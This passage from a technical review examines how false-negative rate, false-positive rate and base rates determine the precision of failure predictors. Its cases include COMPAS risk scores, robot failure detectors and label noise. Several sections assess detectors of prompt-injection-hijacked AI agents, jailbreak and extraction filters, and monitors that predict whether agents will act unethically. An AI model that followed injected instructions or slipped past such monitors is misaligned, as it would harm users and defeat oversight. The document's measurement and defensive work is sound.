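This is Bayes' theorem rearranged, and when α is one half it is the same condition as the limit on the FPR above. In most places, between 2% and 5% of released defendants are rearrested for a violent felony before trial. For half of the labels to be correct, the ratio must be at least 19 at a base rate of 5%, 32 at 3% and 99 at 1%. A predictor with an FNR and FPR of 5% has a ratio of exactly 19.

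Pollanen estimates that current tools flag people who go on to reoffend violently at about 2 to 6 times the rate of those who don't. The most direct evidence comes from 4,743 defendants in Broward County, Florida, scored by a tool called COMPAS. It rated 39.6% of those who reoffended violently as "high risk", compared with 9.2% of the others, a ratio of 4.3. Precision was 47%, but this was with a broad definition of violent reoffending, which gave a base rate of 17.3%. With the same ratio and a base rate of 3%, precision would be 12%. For other tools, Pollanen infers the ratio from the area under the ROC curve, which is weaker evidence because the ratio depends on the threshold.

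A tool's developer could raise the threshold to get a higher ratio, but the tool would then miss more of the people it is meant to identify. Pollanen points out that one widely used tool, with an area under the curve of 0.64 to 0.66, would have to flag very few people to do this. The normal model suggests that, with an area of 0.65 and equal spreads, a ratio of 32 requires a threshold that catches about one in a billion of those who go on to offend.

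Recalibrating the scores doesn't help either. If a transformation keeps people in the same order of risk, the corresponding threshold flags the same people, so the FNR and FPR don't change. The base-rate correction described earlier has the same limitation.

The objection Pollanen considers strongest is that the base rate comes from released defendants, and judges may have detained the most dangerous ones. The true base rate would then be higher and the required ratio lower. Pollanen replies that even if the base rate doubled from 3% to 6%, the required ratio would still be about 16. A study comparing defendants who went before stricter and more lenient judges also found that releasing borderline defendants raised violent crime by only about half a percentage point.

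The choice of 50% is harder to defend as a general standard. Pollanen bases it on an analogy with "more likely than not" in civil law and doesn't claim that courts require it. The suggested alternative is to tell judges how many people they would detain for each violent offence prevented. If detention always prevents the offence, this number is one divided by the precision. At a precision of 11%, it is about nine people, eight of whom would not have offended.

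Pollanen also constructs two groups with the same 3% base rate and the same 62.4% of future offenders flagged. Heavier policing gives people in the second group more recorded risk factors, even if they will never offend. The FPR is 1.1% in the first group and 14.8% in the second, so precision is 64% in the first and 11% in the second. These figures are calculated from assumed numbers, but they show that FPRs can differ widely between groups in a population, which a single overall FPR doesn't show.

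### Detectors of hijacked AI agents

Attackers can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the emails, web pages and files it reads. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) studies detectors that examine the records of finished sessions and send suspicious ones to an analyst. Here, a hijacked session counts as a failure.

The researchers first audited eleven published evaluations of such detectors. In the test sets that contained both normal and abnormal sessions, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of cases, though successful attacks are probably much rarer in ordinary use. None of the evaluations varied the share of anomalies, and six reported no test on a second benchmark or source of data.

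The researchers then tested four detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic sessions. They trained three on sessions from the benchmark: a logistic regression using counts of each tool and ten features of the agent's behaviour, a neural network given the sequence of tool calls, and a classifier given the full text. They set the thresholds for these three to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. The fourth, AlignmentCheck, is a published prompt for having a language model judge whether each action serves the user's request. They tested it with two models, using its own decision rule.

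| Detector | Area under ROC curve | Attacks caught | FPR | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Sequence network | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Text classifier | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

About half of the test sessions were attacks, so roughly 80% of the logistic regression's alerts were correct. At a 2% attack rate, the same detector with the same threshold would give 12.2 false alerts for every correct one. At 0.1%, only 0.4% of its alerts would be correct.

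The text classifier had perfect precision because it raised no false alarms on 825 harmless sessions. With 95% confidence, its FPR is therefore at most about 0.4%, which guarantees a precision of only 77% at a 2% attack rate. The classifier had also learned to recognise AgentDrift's templates for each kind of session. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of real models, it ranked sessions about as well as chance, with an area under the curve of 0.52. The other detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better there.

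AlignmentCheck ranked AgentDojo sessions well with both Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with an area under the curve of 0.93 for each. With Llama 3.3, however, it flagged 17.3% of the harmless sessions, so its precision would be 9.6% if 2% of sessions were attacks. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of the harmless sessions, and its precision at the same attack rate would be 32% (95% interval 20% to 59%).

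#### The mix of harmless sessions

A detector's FPR also depends on which harmless sessions it is run on. The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. Hard negatives made up 27% of the harmless sessions in the test, so the overall FPR was 19.2%.

At a 2% attack rate, the detector's precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. With only ordinary sessions, reducing the attack rate from 2% to about 0.6% would lower precision by the same amount. A bound on the FPR therefore supports a claim about precision only for a similar mix of successful runs. Abbasi and colleagues recommend stating the mix behind every precision figure and reporting the FPR separately for each kind of harmless session.

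#### Tools the detector has not seen

In another test, the researchers replaced the names of some tools with a marker for an unknown tool, as if the agent had started using new ones. When every tool was unknown, the logistic regression's false-positive rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7% and the sequence network's rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Even if the detectors caught every attack at those rates, their precision at a 2% attack rate would be about 3%, compared with 2% for choosing sessions at random.

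Both detectors depended on inputs that training had never covered. When none of the tools were known, the logistic regression shifted every session's score toward an attack by the same amount. The sequence network had a numerical representation for unknown tools, but training had never adjusted its values. Replacing a fifth of the tool names with the unknown marker during training kept the sequence network's false-positive rate between 5.3% and 7.0%, however many tools were new.

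Results were similar when the researchers held out a whole domain, such as email or banking, along with all its tools. The logistic regression's FPR was between 50% and 72% on the held-out domains, compared with 12% to 32% when it trained on them. Adjusting the threshold on 200 unlabelled sessions from the new domain lowered its average FPR to between 22% and 31%, which is still far too high when attacks are rare. A bound proved on the old tools would not have covered either change, because the harmless sessions were different.

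AgentDrift is synthetic, and no two of its domains share a tool, so moving between them is a more extreme change than most agents would face. The study also tested only the researchers' own detectors and their adaptations of published ones, so its figures don't measure how the eleven audited detectors would perform. The precision figures for rare attacks need fewer assumptions because they are calculated directly from the measured rates.

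### Whether to report precision or the two rates

Scott and colleagues argue for precision because the FPR describes a single future case, while users often have to judge many. With an FPR of 5%, a thousand harmless cases produce 50 false alarms, which may be too many to investigate. A limit on the false discovery rate, which is one minus precision, guarantees that at least a certain share of investigations will find a real problem. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) adds that people who receive too many false alarms may start to ignore the correct ones. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the area under the ROC curve for problems where the share of false alarms among detections matters.

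A medical image competition shows how uninformative the area under the ROC curve can be. In *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) asked eleven teams to detect early cancer in images of the oesophagus. They measured precision at the threshold that catches 90% of cancers, with 100 harmless images for every cancer. One team's system had an area of 0.78 in the development phase, but its precision was about 1%, no better than flagging every image. In the final test, precision remained low for most teams, although several ranked the images well.

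Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, defend the two error rates as measures for imbalanced data. They simulated classifiers on datasets with different shares of positive cases, keeping the scores within each class the same. The ROC curve didn't change, because the classifier separated the classes equally well in each dataset. But at one point on the curve, precision was 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99. Precision depends on the base rate as well as the two error rates, so higher precision on one dataset may reflect a larger share of positives rather than a better classifier.

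*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) showed that two classifiers can have the same area under the ROC curve but very different precision among their highest-scoring cases. Richardson and colleagues, responding partly to that paper, argue that the ROC curves themselves show this difference, and suggest measuring the area only up to a false-positive rate (FPR) of about 10%. That range is still too wide for very rare failures. At a base rate of 0.1%, at least half of the warnings can be correct only if the FPR is at most 0.1%, which is the first hundredth of the range.

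Much of this dispute is about areas under curves, which average over many thresholds. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the area under the precision-recall curve is not generally better than the area under the ROC curve for rare outcomes, and that it can favour improvements for groups in which the outcome is more common. Neither area gives the number of false alarms at the single threshold an operator uses.

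At a single threshold, the FNR and FPR measure how well the predictor separates failures from successes, and a developer can prove bounds on them before knowing where the predictor will be used. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which tests AI monitors of misbehaviour, reports both rates because a miss lets misbehaviour go undetected and frequent false alarms overwhelm the people who review them. A reviewer who wants to know how likely a flagged run is to be a real failure in a particular place needs the precision instead.

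Precision is often easier to check in use than the FNR, because the operator investigates warnings anyway, while measuring the FNR requires finding failures among the runs without a warning. For a fixed predictor, the bound of Scott and colleagues puts the true precision, with 95% confidence, within 5.6 percentage points of the observed precision after 590 warnings and within 19 points after 50. This bound applies only at the base rate where the operator collected the warnings, and it does not limit the rate of missed failures.

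A report can include both kinds of information. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI monitors can predict from an agent's early, innocent-looking steps whether it will later act unethically. It reports the FNR together with precision at a stated base rate of 8%. Roughly that share of the requests people send to chatbots is malicious, and the paper acknowledges that this is only a proxy for how often AI models misbehave.

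The paper counts a monitor as informative if its FNR is at most 25% and its precision is at least 70%. At a base rate of 8% and an FNR of 25%, reaching that precision requires an FPR of at most 2.8%. None of the seven models in the main comparison met both conditions. Gemma3-27B missed only 13.9% of the unethical cases, but its precision was 35%. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 30.8%. It met both conditions in one of the five domains, academic life, where it missed 22%.

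The paper states the base rate, so readers can calculate the FPR and then work out the precision at other base rates. The instruct version of Qwen3-30B came closest to meeting both conditions, with an FNR of 26.8% and a precision of 89%, which imply an FPR of about 0.8%. If only 1% of agent runs were heading towards an unethical act, its precision would fall to about 49%, and at 0.1% it would fall to about 9%.

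## When bounded rates stop holding

The precision calculations above assume that the FNR and FPR stay the same when the base rate changes. A bound on the FNR still holds at a new base rate if failing runs have the same distribution of scores as the calibration failures, and a bound on the FPR still holds if successful runs have the same distribution of scores as the calibration successes. Farid and colleagues make the stronger assumption that new environments come from the same distribution as the training environments, which also fixes the base rate.

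Suppose a robot arm fails only when a motor cuts out at random. The manufacturer switches to a cheaper motor that cuts out three times as often, and each cut-out looks the same as before. The base rate rises from 1% to 3%, but the false-negative and false-positive rates stay the same. If both are 5%, precision rises from 16% to 37%.

In the earlier drone example, by contrast, the drone crashes on 40% of cluttered flights and 2% of open ones. Suppose its predictor misses 3% of crashes in clutter and 40% of crashes in the open. Suppose it also raises false alarms on 10% of successful cluttered flights and 1% of successful open ones. The table shows what happens when the drone moves to an area with fewer cluttered spaces.

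| | Half of flights cluttered | 10% of flights cluttered |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 21% | 5.8% |
| Share of crashes that happen in clutter | 95% | 69% |
| FNR | 4.8% | 14.5% |
| FPR | 4.4% | 1.6% |

The FNR triples, even though the drone, the predictor and the danger of each kind of flight are unchanged. A 5% bound on the FNR from the first area would be wrong in the second, because a larger share of the crashes there happen in the open.

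### One average over several kinds of failure

An FNR is an average over every kind of failure in the calibration data, so it can be low even if the predictor never detects one kind. Suppose this kind makes up 4% of failures and the overall FNR is 5%. The table shows what happens if this kind grows to half of all failures.

| | Calibration failures | Missed | Failures in use | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
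| Kind the predictor never detects | 40 | 40 | 500 | 500 |
| All other kinds | 960 | 10 | 500 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 1,000 | 505 (50.5%) |

The FNR rises from 5% to 50.5%, and this can happen without any change in the base rate.

The harm depends on why the mix changed. If engineers repair 96% of the other failures, the undetected kind grows to about half of the total and the FNR is about 50%, but the number of missed failures falls from 50 to about 40 over the same number of runs. If the undetected kind instead becomes 24 times as common, the FNR is also about 50%, but the number of missed failures rises to about 970.

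An operator who can bound how much the mix of failures changes can still bound the FNR. If no kind of failure's share exceeds k times its share in calibration, and the predictor misses each kind as often as before, the FNR is at most k times its old value. In the example, k is 12.5, so the bound is 62.5%. The bound doesn't cover kinds of failure that never occurred in calibration.

A perfect test result can also hide a weakness. If the predictor never detects one type of failure that makes up 1% of all failures, a test with 59 failures has a 55% chance of including none of that type. The developer could then see no misses and correctly conclude that the FNR is at most 5%, without learning that this type exists.

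#### Bounding each kind separately

A 5% limit on every kind of failure holds for any mix of them, but proving it takes at least 59 failures of each kind. Collecting 59 of the kind that makes up 4% of failures would take about 1,475 failures in total from ordinary operation. At a base rate of 1%, that is about 147,500 runs, compared with 5,900 for a 5% limit on the overall FNR. For 95% confidence that the limits for twenty kinds all hold together, the developer needs 117 failures of each kind instead of 59.

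Setting a separate FNR limit for each kind of failure can also raise the FPR, because one threshold has to work even for the kind that is hardest to detect. Suppose successful runs have scores distributed as N(0,1), most failures as N(3,1) and one rare kind as N(1,1). Catching 95% of the common failures gives an FPR of 9%. Catching 95% of the rare kind as well requires a much lower threshold, which raises the FPR to 74%.

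Another approach is to train a classifier that identifies the kind of failure, with a cap on its error for each kind. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026) study this problem in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* and note that sometimes no classifier can meet all the caps. Their caps are also stricter than a failure predictor needs, because confusing one kind of failure with another counts as an error even though either answer would trigger a warning.

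#### Detectors of malicious prompts

The error rates of real detectors can differ greatly from one category to another. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested detectors of malicious prompts on about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The table compares two published filters, PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard, with a simple classifier that Fomin trained on a language model's internal activity and tested only on datasets left out of its training. The first four rows show the share of malicious prompts that each detector caught.

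| Category | PromptGuard 2 | LlamaGuard | Fomin's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 59.5% |
| Indirect injection | 37.3% | 27.4% | 53.1% |
| Extraction | 100% | 15.2% | 68.7% |
| FPR on harmless prompts | 0.4% | 3.0% | 3.7% |

The mix of categories can determine which filter catches more malicious prompts. If 90% of malicious prompts are harmful requests and 10% are extraction attempts, LlamaGuard catches 89% and PromptGuard 2 catches 43%. With the proportions reversed, LlamaGuard catches 23% and PromptGuard 2 catches 94%.

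Separate bounds for these four categories might still not be enough. At a lower threshold, Fomin's classifier caught 91% of the harmful requests in one dataset and 43% in another. A bound for "harmful requests" would therefore depend on which dataset the new requests resembled. The false-alarm rate also varied, from 0.4% on one set of harmless instructions to 17.4% on a collection of company emails.

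Fomin also measured how much a conventional test overstates performance on new sources. In the conventional test, the training data included prompts from one dataset of extraction attempts, and the classifier missed 0.5% of 27,728 other prompts from that dataset. A classifier trained without that dataset missed 20.6% of its prompts. With so many test prompts, the exact binomial method would put the FNR in the conventional test below 0.6%, but that bound would apply only to new prompts of the same kind.

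One likely reason is that a classifier can learn to recognise the dataset instead of the attack. Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising the dataset was enough to label its prompts correctly. A second classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the same internal activity 89% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none raised average accuracy on unseen datasets by more than 0.7 percentage points. Abbasi and colleagues found a similar weakness in detectors of hijacked agents. The detectors' false alarms rose sharply when the agents used unfamiliar tools.

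### Robots under changed conditions

*SAFECAST*, published in August 2026, tests what happens when a robot's surroundings change after calibration. It builds on SAFE, which limits the false-positive rate by calibrating on successful runs. SAFECAST adds runs with distracting objects or reworded instructions to both training and calibration. The researchers compared the two detectors on altered tasks, using two robot-control models in simulation and two on a real arm.

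The results for π0, one of the models, show that the FPR can far exceed its limit under such changes. In simulation, 35.7% of its 2,406 test runs failed, and both detectors caught nearly all of the failures. With the FPR limit set at 10%, SAFE's F1 score of 0.81 implies an actual FPR of about 27%, and SAFECAST's score of 0.90 implies about 13%. Calibrating on altered runs brought the FPR much closer to its limit.

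On the real arm, the main problem was missed failures. The test included new objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting, and about 58% of π0's runs failed. At the same 10% limit, SAFE's F1 score was only 0.17, so it must have missed more than 70% of the failures, whatever its FPR was. SAFECAST's score was 0.30, so it missed at least 47%. Neither result breaks a guarantee, because calibration on successes never limited the FNR. But an operator who checked only the false alarms might not have noticed the missed failures.

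SAFECAST improved the average F1 score for all four combinations of model and setting. For π0 on the real arm, the average rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but a detector that always warned would have scored 0.73. A detector can therefore improve its F1 score and still be poor. The higher score doesn't make constant warnings the better policy, since F1 can favour them.

Detection was generally worse when the researchers also varied the lighting, the tabletop and the grammar of the instructions than when they used only distracting objects and simple rewording. A developer therefore can't assume that a more varied calibration set will improve the detector in every new setting.

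Replacing the robot's controller can also invalidate a bound. On the same simulated tests, OpenVLA failed on 71.1% of runs, about twice π0's rate. If the two models also fail in different ways, an FNR measured on one may not apply to the other.

### Wrong labels

A bound can be wrong even when conditions stay the same, because some successes may be labelled as failures, or the reverse. When failures are rare, mislabelling even a small share of successes can distort the measured FNR. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs fail and a reviewer wrongly labels 1% of the successes as failures. This adds 99 successes to the 100 real failures. A predictor with an FNR and FPR of 5% would correctly give no warning on about 94 of those successes, but the developer would count each as a miss. Together with the 5 real failures the predictor missed, this would make about 99 misses among 199 labelled failures, a measured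 FNR of about 50%.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a filter for harmful prompts, describes this kind of distortion. The smaller version had an average FNR of 9.5% on seven benchmarks. Its developers reviewed the remaining errors and concluded that most of the apparent misses were harmless prompts mislabeled as harmful. The true FNR may therefore be lower, but reviewing only the errors can't reveal harmful prompts that both the benchmark and the filter wrongly marked as safe.

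#### Correcting a threshold for mislabelled runs

In *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021) study how wrong labels affect the order-statistic algorithm. They assume that mislabelling is random within each true class, so a failure that is hard to detect is no more likely to have the wrong label than an obvious one. Under this assumption, the usual algorithm still keeps the FNR below its limit. But successes mislabelled as failures tend to have low scores, so they pull the threshold down and cause unnecessary false alarms.

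In the paper's example, the two classes have the score distributions N(0,1) and N(2,1) used earlier, and 15% of the runs labelled as failures are really successes. A threshold that misses exactly 5% of the labelled failures misses only 0.6% of the real ones. Its FPR is 70%, compared with 36% for the threshold that would be chosen if all the labels were correct.

To correct for this, let p be the share of labelled failures that really failed, and q the share of labelled successes that really failed. For any threshold, let G₁ be the share of labelled failures that score below it and G₀ the share of labelled successes that do. Then

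true FNR = G₁ − [(1 − p)/(p − q)] × (G₀ − G₁)

The subtracted term is the part of the apparent FNR that comes from wrong labels. With correct labels p is 1, so the term is zero. The adjusted algorithm uses the formula as follows:

1. Train the score on some of the labelled runs.
2. Take a separate group of labelled failures and treat each of their scores as a possible threshold. For each one, calculate a high-confidence upper limit on the share of labelled failures below it.
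3. Estimate the correction term for each threshold from further labelled failures and successes.
4. Subtract the correction from the limit, and choose the highest threshold for which the result is no more than the target FNR.

In the example, q is also 15%. With plenty of data, the algorithm could leave about 14% of the labelled failures below the threshold and still miss only 5% of the real ones. The FPR would return to about 36%.

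The developer has to estimate how common wrong labels are and err on the low side. An overestimate makes the correction too large, which sets the threshold too high and can push the FNR above its limit. Yao and colleagues found that even estimates that are right on average don't give reliable control, because some of them will be too high. They suggest asking experts for a level of mislabelling that the true level almost certainly exceeds.

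Zhang and colleagues object that such knowledge is rarely available, and that very cautious figures give little improvement over ignoring the problem. Their method estimates the mislabelling from the labelled data. This requires a further assumption, because different combinations of score distributions and labelling errors can produce the same data. They assume that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a linear function of features the developer chooses. If this assumption is badly wrong, the estimated error rates can be wrong too.

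#### When people miss rare cases

Both corrections assume that labelling errors are random within each class, but people may be more likely to overlook subtle failures, and the predictor may miss these too. Suppose 70 of 100 failures are obvious and 30 are subtle. Reviewers label all the obvious ones correctly but only 10 of the subtle ones. If the predictor catches every obvious failure and half of the subtle ones, its FNR is 15%. Measured on the 80 labelled failures, it is about 6%. A bound based on these labels could be too low, which is more dangerous than the excess caution in the example from Yao and colleagues.

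People also miss more cases when those cases are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average. Majority votes among seven students missed even more. Voting helps when each person is usually right, but if most people would miss a case, a majority of the seven voters will probably miss it too.

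The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a platform for labelling medical images. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the images to be labelled. Participants also received feedback on images with known answers. When 20% of these feedback images showed cancerous cells, the combined yes-or-no answers of nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells, and image classifiers trained on those answers missed 24%.

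Showing equal numbers of cancerous and healthy cells in the feedback reduced misses but increased false alarms. Another remedy was to ask participants for probabilities, then use the images with known answers to correct both the individual responses and the group averages. When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, this lowered the group's miss rate to about 9%, with false alarms on about 3% of healthy cells. Correcting only the individual responses raised the group's miss rate to more than half of the cancerous cells.

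Epping and colleagues could measure these errors because specialists had already labelled the images. A developer who relies on ordinary reviewers needs a similar check, including on runs labelled as successes, because those include the failures that reviewers overlooked.

### Outcomes hidden by the warning

When every warning stops the run, the operator doesn't learn which of the stopped runs would have failed. In the earlier table of 1,000 runs, the operator would see 64 stopped runs, 5 failures without a warning and 931 successes. The FNR could be anywhere from 7% (5/69), if all 64 stopped runs would have failed, to 100%, if none would have. It was 25% in that example, but the operator couldn't work that out from these records alone.

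Leaving out the stopped runs doesn't solve the problem, because the only failures left would be the ones the predictor missed, which all scored below the threshold. A developer who recalibrated on them would set the threshold much lower and get far more false alarms.

Farid and colleagues obtained the missing labels by repeating the stopped drone flights without the predictor and by letting the robot arm continue after a warning. Letting a run continue shows its actual outcome, but this is practical only when a failure does little damage. A repeated run can end differently than the original would have. For example, if a gust pushes the drone off course and triggers a warning, the repeated flight may succeed even though the original would have crashed.

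An operator could instead let a random tenth of flagged runs continue and count each one ten times when estimating the error rates. Choosing at random avoids continuing only the runs that look safe, but it allows some predicted failures to happen. Where that is too dangerous, the operator could use a simulator, with the limits described earlier.

### Runs that are not independent

The high-confidence bounds also assume that the calibration runs are independent. Suppose a developer collects 59 failures by repeating six faults with small variations, and the predictor catches them all. If the predictor always catches either every version of a fault or none, the test has only six independent results. The 95% upper limit on the FNR is then 39%, rather than the 5% that 59 independent failures would give.

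*HaloGuard 1.0* addresses a related problem, because its data contained many versions and translations of the same prompt. It put all versions of a prompt, together with their harmless counterpart, in only one of the training, evaluation and test sets, so the filter isn't tested on a variation of a prompt it saw in training. But versions within the test set are still related, so a bound should count each group of versions as one case.
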